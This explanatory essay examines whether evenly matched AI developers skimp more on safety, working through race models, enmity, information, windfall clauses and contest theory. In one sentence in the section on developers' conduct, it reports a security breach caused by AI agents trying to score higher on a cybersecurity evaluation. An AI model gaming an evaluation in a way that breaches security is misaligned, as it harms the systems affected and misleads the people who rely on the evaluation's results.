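# Whether a Level Playing Field Makes AI Racers Cut More Safety Corners

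## What it means for an AI race to be close

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build very powerful AI first, or to stay ahead as everyone's systems improve. The race is close, or the playing field level, when the capability gap (the distance between the leading developer and the next one) is small. Many people who write about AI risk think close races are more dangerous. Testing a system, securing it and studying how it behaves all take staff, computing power and time that a developer could use to get ahead. A developer with a long lead gains little by skimping on this work, since it will probably win anyway. When rivals are level, being slightly less careful can change who wins. Both can see this, so each has reason to fear that the other will cut back on safety.

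*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the claim the mathematical form that later authors usually start from. In its model, when all the teams know one another's abilities, the risk of disaster rises as the gap between the top two shrinks. But in some other models, a team that is behind takes risks that an evenly matched team would refuse, and in others, evenly matched teams slow down together. Most of the disagreement comes from assumptions that the informal argument leaves out, such as how much the rivals hate losing to each other and how much luck determines the winner.

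### The parts of a race model

A race model has two or more competitors. They are profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), and states competing for a new military technology in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Each competitor has a capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how fast a firm could build the AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

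In the simplest models, each competitor then picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). This level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster if it wins the race, so if a developer with a safety level of 0.8 wins, there is a one-in-five chance that its AI causes a disaster.

The choice is hard because of the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that precautions slow a developer down, so that each unit of safety lowers its chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both define performance as capability minus safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as a fact about the technology that building a human-level AI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building a safe one. The trade-off probably holds for some precautions and not for others. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance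 Work?* (2025) points out, safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so for many kinds of accident fierce competition should increase safety spending. The paper's concern is research on rare catastrophes, which the companies neglect.

A contest success function turns the competitors' performance into each one's chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues use the extreme case, in which the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck and add a measure of decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. When decisiveness is low, a weaker team may well win, because research is partly guesswork.

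To represent the stakes, modellers usually set the value of winning safely at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0. A rival's safe success is worth somewhere from 0 to 1, and enmity measures how far below 1 it falls. At enmity 0, a developer values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at enmity 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 1 is a strong assumption for two companies, though somewhat less so for two hostile states.

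In these models, a disaster usually harms everyone equally, whoever's AI causes it, and the results depend heavily on how this affects the choice to race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared loss cancels out when a player compares racing with waiting, so fear of it restrains nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses lowers the risk, and racing flat out stops being an equilibrium when the danger is high enough. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk alone.

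Finally, the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each competitor's choice is the best one given the others' choices. An equilibrium can be an outcome that none of the competitors likes. Armstrong and colleagues describe how real teams might reach one by trimming their precautions slightly in response to each other, and then slightly more, until no team gains by trimming further.

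### Two developers and one choice

In an example with made-up numbers, developers A and B can each take full precautions, which guarantee a safe AI, or skimp, which leaves a one-in-five chance of disaster if that developer wins. Each values its own safe success at 100, the other's safe success at 20 and a disaster at 0. They are equally capable, so if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one skimps, it wins 80% of the time.

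If both are careful, each has an expected value of 60, because it gets 100 half the time and 20 the other half. If only A skimps, A wins 80 times in 100, and 64 of those wins are safe. B wins safely the other 20 times. A's expected value rises to 68, so A prefers to skimp. B's drops to about 33, and B can raise it to 48 by skimping too.

| | B is careful | B skimps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | A 60, B 60 | A 33, B 68 |
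| **A skimps** | A 68, B 33 | A 48, B 48 |

Each developer does better by skimping whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right corner, where both skimp. They have the same chance of winning as before, but both are worse off because the race now carries a 20% risk of disaster. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

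Now suppose that A has a long lead. With equal precautions it wins about 94 times in 100, and if B alone skimps, A still wins 80 times in 100. (Skimping alone multiplies a developer's odds of winning by four here, as it did between equals.) Staying careful is then worth about 83 to A and skimping in return about 76, because skimping would add only a few wins while putting at risk a race that A mostly wins anyway. So A stays careful. B has little to lose and does skimp, but it wins only one race in five, and the overall risk of disaster is 4%. This example clearly supports the view that close races are more dangerous.

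Small changes to the example can undo this result, though. If each of two equals valued the other's safe success at 60 instead of 20, a developer with a careful rival would expect 80 from staying careful and only 76 from skimping. Mutual care and mutual skimping would then both be equilibria, so the pair could end up in either. If luck mattered more, so that skimping alone raised a developer's chance of winning from 50 in 100 to only 55, both would stay careful whatever the other did, even though they were level. A laggard also need not gamble as B did. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that deploy risky technologies, a laggard whose rival is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up.

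### Four meanings of "closer"

So far "close" has meant a small capability gap. People who write about AI races also use the word, or words like "more competitive", to mean at least three other things.

The race between American and Chinese AI developers looks close if the capability gap is measured in months, but lopsided if it is measured in computing power. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few months of research are a poor measure of the American edge, which is really about nine times as much AI computing power.

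The **spread of possible capabilities** is the range from which the competitors' abilities come. In the 2013 model, each team's capability is a random draw between zero and some maximum, and a lower maximum makes the race more dangerous. This result is partly about rivals being closer together, but the maximum also represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When the maximum is low, cutting corners can make up for almost any lack of skill. That is a property of the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues think there is little anyone can do about it. A narrow spread makes a small gap between teams more likely, but two teams can also draw nearly the same capability from a very wide range.

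The **number of competitors** is distinct from how close they are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with showing that when an industry splits into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed. That result could hold even if one firm were well in front. When capabilities are random draws, more competitors do tend to mean a smaller gap. In the 2013 set-up, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth of it with five. But adding competitors who are far behind does not change the leader's margin.

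The remaining meaning is **knowledge of where rivals stand**. Modellers compare three cases: no information, in which developers do not know even their own capability; private information, in which each knows only its own; and public information, in which everyone knows everyone's. A race can be lopsided while the leader believes it is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. By their account, the government chose speed partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Better knowledge would have reduced the pressure to move fast, but it might have increased that pressure if the two sides had been level.

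The same event or policy can affect these four differently. If the second and third developers merge, there are fewer competitors and probably a smaller gap. Export controls on chips are aimed at the gap and don't change the number of developers. Published test scores let developers see where they stand but don't, by themselves, change anyone's position. Citing a result about the number of teams to support chip controls therefore confuses the number of competitors with the gap between them, which is an easy mistake to make because the 2013 paper has results on all four.

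### What rests on the answer

The claim is used most directly to argue for protecting a lead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that he worried about the United States and China being "neck and neck at every stage", because then it would be rational for both to keep pushing. He wanted export controls to widen the American lead. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe, though he allowed that this might be futile. Rivals within the West did not worry him in the same way, since one law can bind them all.

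Amodei's argument requires that a lead remove the pressure to skimp on safety, and that the leader then use part of its lead for safety work, which nothing forces it to do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) addresses the second step by calling for pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the same essay urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and that President Trump, who attacked the call for pacing, agrees about stopping China from catching up. A lead can give the leader a reason to be cautious or a reason to speed up to protect it.

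The claim that close races are dangerous is also used to argue for keeping training methods secret, on the grounds that published methods help laggards catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be thirteen to fourteen months behind American ones, about twice the present gap, if they could not follow them closely. It lists distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), research blog posts and stolen secrets among the ways they do so. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend secrecy in some circumstances, but they mean secrecy about how capable each team is. A developer could easily hide that while publishing its training methods, or the reverse.

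The third use is in arguments for having fewer developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

### The kinds of evidence

Formal models can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and which assumption makes two models disagree. But they can't establish whether skimping on safety speeds a developer up, or by how much, and the result in the example above depends on the size of that speedup.

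Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. An experimenter can set the gap between players exactly, which is impossible in the real industry. But the players are not running companies, and they face no real disaster.

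Field studies of other contests, such as competition between firms to innovate, cover people who have real money or careers at stake. They are limited as evidence about AI races because the person who takes the risk in an ordinary contest often bears most of the harm. That is closer to the personal risk in *To regulate or not* than to a disaster that everyone shares.

The conduct of AI developers is the most relevant evidence and the hardest to interpret. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face, caused by AI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports, and Amodei said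 that no safety incident caused the delay. Both companies have strong rivals, so these pauses seem to count against the simple version of the claim, but they do not refute it. The claim is about how much more careful the same company would have been with a longer lead, which nobody can observe.

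## The 2013 model behind the claim

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the model in October 2013 as an eight-page technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version of it in 2016. Armstrong and colleagues collected no data. They wanted to know which features of a race make it more dangerous, and they expected the answers to apply to other technologies with a large reward for arriving first. Later authors often cite the model for results that have little to do with how close the race is. For instance, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* credits it with showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, which is a point about enmity. The claim about close races comes from only one of the model's three cases, in which every team knows every other team's capability.

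### The rules of the race

In the 2013 model, each of n teams draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) is certain to win. A team with a capability of 0.9 that takes full precautions (s = 1) scores −0.1, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 that takes none.

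Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. The level of enmity is the same for all teams. Armstrong and colleagues note that e could be above 1 if teams hated each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but they exclude that case.

Since the winner's AI is safe with probability s, the winner has an expected payoff of s, and a team that loses to it has an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Winning instead of losing therefore gains a team s times e. This gain shrinks when enmity, e, falls. It also shrinks when the likely winner is careless, because a disaster would leave nothing to win.

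### When everyone knows the gap

Suppose the leader has chosen a safety level s. The second team starts behind by the capability gap, so to overtake it must give up slightly more than that amount of safety relative to the leader. It would then win with a safety level just under s − gap, and that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It is indifferent between the two when

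s − gap = s(1 − e), which gives s = gap/e.

The second team does better by overtaking if the leader's safety level is above gap/e, and would rather lose otherwise. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be while still winning, so it chooses gap/e, or full safety if gap/e is more than 1.

With enmity at 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1, or a 90% chance of disaster. People who say that close races are dangerous have this result in mind.

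Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and enmity of 1. If the leader tries a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.3. The second team can beat that with any safety level below 0.5, and it will, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader then has to cut its own safety to get back in front, and the second team cuts again. This stops only when the second team's safety level reaches 0, which leaves the leader at 0.1. With enmity at 0.5, the cutting stops sooner, at 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the second team. At that point, winning with a safety level of 0.1 is worth 0.1 to the second team. Losing is also worth 0.1, because the leader has a 20% chance of succeeding safely and that success is worth half as much to the second team as its own. The second team therefore has no reason to cut further.

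Enmity and the gap appear in the formula only as a ratio, so halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the leader's gap. If the rivals' enmity is 0.1, a gap of 0.1 is enough for full safety.

The second team is always less careful than the leader, but its carelessness does no harm in the model because it loses. The leader would still have won if every team had taken full precautions, so cutting corners only adds risk.

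For enmity below 1, there are also equilibria in which both teams are less careful than in the gap/e equilibrium, which Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. In these, the second team sets its safety so low that it would regret winning. That seems an odd way to behave, so gap/e is a reasonable choice, but it is the safest of the equilibria.

### When developers cannot see the gap

Armstrong and colleagues think the no-information case, in which teams do not know even their own capability, is less strange than it sounds. Research groups know their staff and resources, but they don't know how hard AI is to build or which approach will work.

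Since the teams all know equally little, they choose the same safety level, and each wins one race in n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and each extra win is worth s times e. The price is that its AI is riskier by d in all the races that it would have won anyway, which are 1 in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1.

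In the private-information case, where x is a team's own capability, the same kind of reasoning gives

s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1.

With two teams and enmity of 1, a team's safety level is half its own capability. Strong teams are more careful because extra risk would jeopardize a win they already expect. A weak team wins only when its rival is weaker, which is rare, so it loses little by being careless. Races in this model are therefore most dangerous when the winner is weak.

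Neither formula contains the gap. The table gives the winner's safety level for three pairs of teams, with µ and enmity both set to 1.

| Capabilities of the two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

When the weaker team's capability rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the leader changes its behaviour only if it can see the rise. So the actual gap affects how careful developers are only when capabilities are public. A leader that wrongly believes it is far ahead would be careful in a close race, and one that wrongly believes a rival is close behind would cut corners unnecessarily.

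### The disaster risk in each case

To find the overall disaster risk, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Their formulas give these figures for two teams:

| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
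| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The no-information case is the safest in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this always holds in their model. They call this "the curse of too much information".

The abstract makes the stronger claim that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The table does not support this as a general statement. When µ is 1, public information is safer than private information at any enmity below 1, and the two are equally safe at 1. When µ is 2, public information is worse unless the rivals are fairly friendly (enmity below about 0.29). The body of the 2013 report does say that public information can be safer than private when enmity and µ are both low.

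The top row is a tie because the leader's average safety level is the same whether or not it can see the gap between the teams. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level equals the gap if it can see it, and half its own capability if it can't. For any given leader's capability, the other team is equally likely to be anywhere below it, so the average gap is also half the leader's capability. But with public information, the risk depends heavily on the gap, and disaster is near certain in the closest races and much less likely in the lopsided ones.

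Lower enmity helps more when capabilities are public. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles gap/e, but under private information it raises safety by only a third, because the divisor falls from 2 to 1.5. Even as enmity approaches zero, the formula for private information gives a disaster risk of about 33% when µ is 1. This is strange for teams that hardly care who wins, but their scores bunch together, so a tiny cut in safety is enough to overtake many possible rivals.

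When capability varies more widely, private information becomes safer than public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private information a winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if every team is weak. This is very unlikely when the range is wide, and the risk falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, two strong teams that happen to be close are enough to create a risk, which falls in proportion to 1/µ. At µ = 4, with two teams and an enmity of 1, the disaster risk is 8% under private information and 23% under public information.

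Some readers took the information result as an argument for secrecy. In *A model of AI development*, an online discussion of the report, one commenter thought it would be useful to point to "whenever people complain about MIRI being too secretive", referring to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. But an organisation that hides its progress still knows its own capability, so secrecy leads to the private case, not the safe case in which nobody knows even their own capability. Whether that is an improvement depends on µ and on enmity. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

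### Assumptions behind the result

The formula gap/e relies on the second team being certain to win if it cuts its safety far enough, which makes overtaking very tempting when the gap is small. If luck also played a part, the same cut would only improve its chance of winning, and the result would be different.

It also assumes that the loser stops, so only the winner's safety counts, even if another team was taking fewer precautions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the same assumption in their model of two states, but they point out that the loser might develop its own AI anyway. This matters a lot to the case for a long lead. When the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader has a safety level of 0.8 and the second team has a safety level of 0. The risk in the model is 20% because the second team gives up. If that team finished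 its system with no precautions, there would be a disaster. It might be more careful once it had lost the race, so the true figure isn't obvious, but 20% is probably too low.

A third assumption is that a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that such a disaster need not kill everyone, since a lesser accident that led to a complete ban on the technology could also hurt all the firms equally. How a disaster compares with losing matters more. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing just as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues think this is wrong for a technology that could end civilisation, so their model allows a disaster to be worse than losing. Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. They take the 15% from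 surveys of AI researchers.

Their formulas make it possible to see how bad a disaster would have to be. Take two bitter enemies that are exactly level, in a race where luck matters only a little. Each would pause alongside a pausing rival only if a disaster were at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that, both race, as in the 2013 model. Above it, a joint pause is also stable. Now give one of them enough of a lead to win nine races in ten when both take the same precautions. That state would pause alongside a pausing rival even if a disaster were no worse than losing. So the pressure to race is still strongest between equals, but a great enough fear of disaster can overcome it. (The preprint has not been through peer review.)

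The teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level only once, and their capabilities never change. A commenter in *A model of AI development* wondered what would happen over several rounds, in which each choice could reveal what a team thinks about its own capability and the risks. The same person suggested a comparison with bank runs, in which everyone leaving their money in the bank and everyone rushing to withdraw it can both be equilibria. The 2013 model has only one equilibrium level of caution for each situation, apart from some odd equilibria that the paper sets aside.

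Another commenter objected that the model includes the advantage of skimping on safety but omits the damage that accidents, security problems and privacy breaches do to a company's reputation. The commenter said that someone recruiting people to the cause of preventing an AI catastrophe could get the answer they wanted by choosing which factors to include. This is a fair complaint about models in general. Customers do pay for safety, such as the air bags that car makers advertise. But concern for reputation prevents accidents best when they are frequent and visible enough for customers to learn from, and it is a weaker restraint on an accident that happens only once, after the race is over. Others in the thread replied that organisations can also protect their reputations by hiding what happened, citing the Soviet silence after the Chernobyl accident.

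Companies may also not know how careful they are being. A firm might let its researchers work without safeguards because it believes that a separate team with remote kill switches has the danger under control. In the model, a developer knows its safety level exactly, and at level 1 the risk is zero by definition. For this reason, one reader of the report doubted the zeros in the no-information case and suspected a simplification. The zeros are correct within the model because no team gains by skimping on safety there, but real precautions may leave some risk even when nobody skimps. Armstrong and colleagues list uncertainty about safety levels among the refinements they did not attempt, along with fuzzy knowledge of capability and different enmities between different pairs of teams. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they cautiously say that the results point towards ways of making AI development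 safer if the results persist in more realistic models.

### If precautions were cheaper

The model also assumes that each unit of added safety reduces capability by one unit. This assumption is easy to drop, but the 2013 report keeps it, so what follows extends the report's argument and is not one of its results.

Suppose that each unit of safety costs k units of capability, so that a team's score is its capability minus k times its safety. To overtake, the second team now has to be less careful than the leader by gap/k. It is indifferent when

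s − gap/k = s(1 − e), which gives s = gap/(ke).

If k is 1, this is the original result. If k is 0.5, precautions slow a team half as much, and the leader is twice as careful at the same gap. With enmity at 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1 when k is 1, 0.2 when k is 0.5, and full safety when k is 0.1. The second team could still gain some ground by dropping its precautions, but not enough to catch up.

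Precautions that slow teams less can therefore offset a shrinking lead. If the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the slowdown from precautions (k) also halves, the leader is exactly as careful as before. For two teams with µ and enmity at 1 and public information, halving k reduces the disaster risk from 67% to 42%, and cutting k to a tenth of its original value reduces the risk to about 10%.

Dividing everyone's capability by k turns the extended model back into the original one, with a range of µ/k. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* accordingly describes µ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Separating k from µ is useful because people can influence how much safety slows developers down. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage. Research that makes testing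 faster, or that finds safety methods with little effect on performance, would also lower k.

Using a single k for all precautions is a simplification. Some, such as basic testing, probably slow developers very little, or not at all on balance, and developers would take those even in a very close race. Others, such as delaying a release for months, may slow them by far more than one unit per unit of safety. The result is then worse than in the 2013 model, because a leader needs a gap of ke to be fully careful. If k is 3 and enmity (e) is 1, it would need a lead of 3, which is impossible if capabilities range only from 0 to 1. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) also treats the severity of the trade-off as a variable, and examines it together with enmity and the competitors' relative knowledge.

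### Lowering enmity by sharing the prize

The remaining number in gap/e is enmity. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce it by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Teams that coordinate might also agree to be more careful than the equilibrium requires when the situation is especially dangerous.

A more formal proposal is the windfall clause, in which firms promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to the 2013 model. The winner donates a share t of the prize, and the firms value donated money somewhat less than money they keep. The paper calls this discount d the donation enmity. If d is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to them. Winners and losers benefit equally from the donations, so only the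 undonated part is left to fight over. In effect, enmity falls from e to

e × (1 − t)/(1 − td).

Suppose two firms have a gap of 0.1, an enmity of 1 and a donation enmity of 0.2. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.1. If both firms pledge half the prize, it rises only to 0.18, but if they pledge about 92%, it reaches 1. Although the leader then gives up nearly all its profits, its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to about 0.82, and the second firm's rises from 0 to about 0.74.

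This is why the firms in the model often want to sign. The worse the race would be without a clause, the more they gain from signing one, so a firm in a close race has more reason to join than one comfortably ahead. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe would only be giving money away. Firms can also sign before they know who is ahead. With two firms, µ of 2 and enmity of 0.5, they gain from pledging the whole windfall if their donation enmity is at most about 0.4. Once they learn one another's capabilities, they would rarely want to withdraw altogether, though the winner would like to negotiate a weaker pledge.

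To get firms to sign, the paper suggests a contract that binds each firm only once all its competitors have joined, so that none has to fear being the only one to give up a prize. The winner still might not pay. A company that had just earned an enormous windfall from AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, which the paper treats as the largest concern about the clause's credibility. The calculation also assumes that a winner can divide the prize and give it away. That is plausible for profits but much less so for the military advantage that two hostile states might be racing for, and the paper leaves competitors other than firms to future research.

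## Why evenly matched rivals try hardest in contests

The idea that close rivals compete harder is much older than AI races. Economists call a competition a contest if competitors spend effort or money to win a prize and cannot recover what they spent if they lose. They have used contest models to study lobbying, research races, promotions and sport. On the usual account, a competitor too far behind to expect to win reduces its effort (the discouragement effect), and the leader can then relax too, so everyone tries harder when rivals are evenly matched. If skimping on safety is another way of trying harder, the same reasoning implies that AI developers will skimp more in close races. But the result has exceptions, and skimping on safety is only partly like effort.

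### A lottery for the prize

The economist Gordon Tullock described the simplest contest in 1980. It works like a lottery in which a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A competitor that puts in three times as much effort as its only rival has a three in four chance of winning.

Suppose the prize is worth v1 to the first competitor and v2 to the second, and their efforts are e1 and e2. The first competitor's expected gain is

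v1 × e1/(e1 + e2) − e1.

A small addition to its effort raises its chance of winning at the rate e2/(e1 + e2)². It keeps adding effort until the last bit brings in only as much as it costs, and so does its rival:

v1 × e2/(e1 + e2)² = 1 and v2 × e1/(e1 + e2)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that the two efforts are in the same ratio as the two values. Putting that back into either equation gives

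total effort = v1v2/(v1 + v2).

The values can also represent ability, with the higher value belonging to the stronger competitor. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a competitor whose effort costs half as much behaves as if the prize were worth twice as much to it.

If both competitors value the prize at 1, each one's effort is 0.25 and the total is 0.5. If one values it at 1.5 and the other at 0.5, the total falls to 0.375, as the usual account predicts. The laggard's effort falls to about 0.09, but the leader does not relax. Its effort rises slightly, to about 0.28, because the prize is now worth more to it.

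### When the greatest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. It is the most decisive kind of contest because luck plays no part. Baye and colleagues note that a lottery contest turns into an all-pay auction as its outcome depends more and more sharply on effort.

When the prize is worth 1 to both competitors, no fixed bid can be an equilibrium. If one always bid 0.4, the other would bid slightly more, and the first would then do better by raising its bid or bidding nothing. Each therefore picks a bid at random between 0 and 1. Their bids add up to 1 on average, the full value of the prize, so neither expects to gain anything.

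If the leader values winning at 1.5 and the laggard at 0.5, the laggard will never bid more than 0.5, so the leader doesn't need to either. The leader picks a bid at random between 0 and 0.5. The laggard bids nothing two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks from the same range. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) derives this equilibrium and uses it to explain why few groups lobby for a political favour and why they spend so little compared with what it is worth.

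| Contest | Values | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lottery | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| All-pay auction | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All-pay auction | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The same gap cuts total effort by a quarter in the lottery and by two thirds in the all-pay auction. In the auction the leader does try less, because its rival has mostly given up.

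The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues has the same rule for winning as an all-pay auction, but its laggard drops all its precautions, whereas the laggard in an all-pay auction usually stops trying. In the model, a team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, just as a bidder in an ordinary auction pays only after winning, so nothing discourages a team that expects to lose from being careless.

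### Why a small push matters most between equals

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, wanted to explain why companies pay their presidents so much more than their vice-presidents. In their model, two workers compete for a promotion. Each one's output is the sum of effort and luck, and the one with the higher output gets the larger salary, however small the margin. Each worker adds effort until

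(larger salary − smaller salary) × g(gap) = the cost of a little more effort.

Here g(gap) is the rate at which a little more effort raises the chance of winning. It depends on how likely the difference in the workers' luck is to exactly offset the gap between them. A little extra effort changes the result only if the contest would otherwise have ended in a near tie, and near ties are most common when the workers are evenly matched.

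The table shows this for luck that follows a bell curve. The gap is in standard deviations of the difference between the two competitors' luck, and the push is an extra effort of 0.1 on the same scale.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning | With a small push | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |

The leader gains about as much from extra effort as the worker who is behind does. So if the only difference between them is that one starts ahead, both cut their effort by the same amount as the lead grows.

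### Contests in which levelling the field does not raise effort

In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) reviewed the standard models and found only one, apart from versions that differ only in notation, in which both competitors reduce their effort as the usual account claims. In the others, a small inequality between competitors typically makes one try harder and the other less hard. They conclude that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in one-round contests.

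In the lottery contest, a leader tries harder when it gets stronger but less hard when its rival gets weaker. Suppose both values start at 1. If the leader's value rises to 1.5, its effort rises from 0.25 to 0.36 and total effort rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the laggard's value instead falls to 0.5, the leader's effort falls to 0.22 and total effort falls to 0.33. Export controls on chips weaken the laggard, while a larger computing budget strengthens the leader. Both widen the gap, but in this model they change the leader's effort in opposite directions.

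The kind of luck matters too. The table above assumed a bell curve, in which small differences in luck are the most common. Drugov and Ryvkin give an example in which all differences within a range are equally likely, so extra effort adds the same amount to the chance of winning whatever the gap between the competitors. If one competitor's effort then counts for more, that competitor's effort rises slightly more than the other's falls. Total effort goes up, but by less than half a per cent when the stronger competitor's ability is 10% higher. In the general model of *Simple equilibria in general contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2022), competitors with different skills usually have an equilibrium in which they choose the same effort.

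An organiser can even benefit from giving one of two equal contestants an arbitrary advantage, as Drugov and Ryvkin (2017) found in *Biased contests for symmetric players*. *On the optimal design of biased contests* (2020) treats this finding as a notable exception, along with work by Fu and colleagues in which an organiser who wants the best performance may give more resources to the firm that is already stronger. Chowdhury, Esteve‐González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, still describe low effort as a frequent result of unequal abilities. Drugov and Ryvkin accept that the one model with a full discouragement effect might fit reality, or that the effect might come from psychology, which the standard models omit.

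They also confine their main results to contests with one round. In a contest with several, the winner of an early round has more to gain from the next one, which could bring it closer to the prize, while the laggard can at best draw level. In some models the laggard gives up as soon as it falls behind. But if losing the whole contest carries a penalty, as it does for AI rivals with high enmity, and competitors care less about distant rewards, a trailing competitor may make a last stand.

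Total effort is probably the wrong measure for AI safety, because the leader's safety level is what counts in the 2013 model. A gap between rivals could lower total effort and still make the race more dangerous if it made the leader push harder.

### Working harder or taking a gamble

Skimping on safety can speed up a developer by a predictable amount. For example, a company that skips a month of testing releases its model a month earlier. The time saved acts like extra effort, and it matters most when rivals are evenly matched.

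It can also be a gamble. A developer might start a very large training run with an untried method and none of the usual checks, which could put it far ahead or waste half a year. The average result might be no better than with the cautious method, but the results would vary more. A laggard can gain from this because an average result would leave it behind. If the spread of luck in the table above doubles, a laggard's chance of winning rises from 16% to 31% when it is one unit behind, and from 2% to 16% when it is two units behind. The leader's chance falls by the same amount. Evenly matched rivals each have a 50% chance either way.

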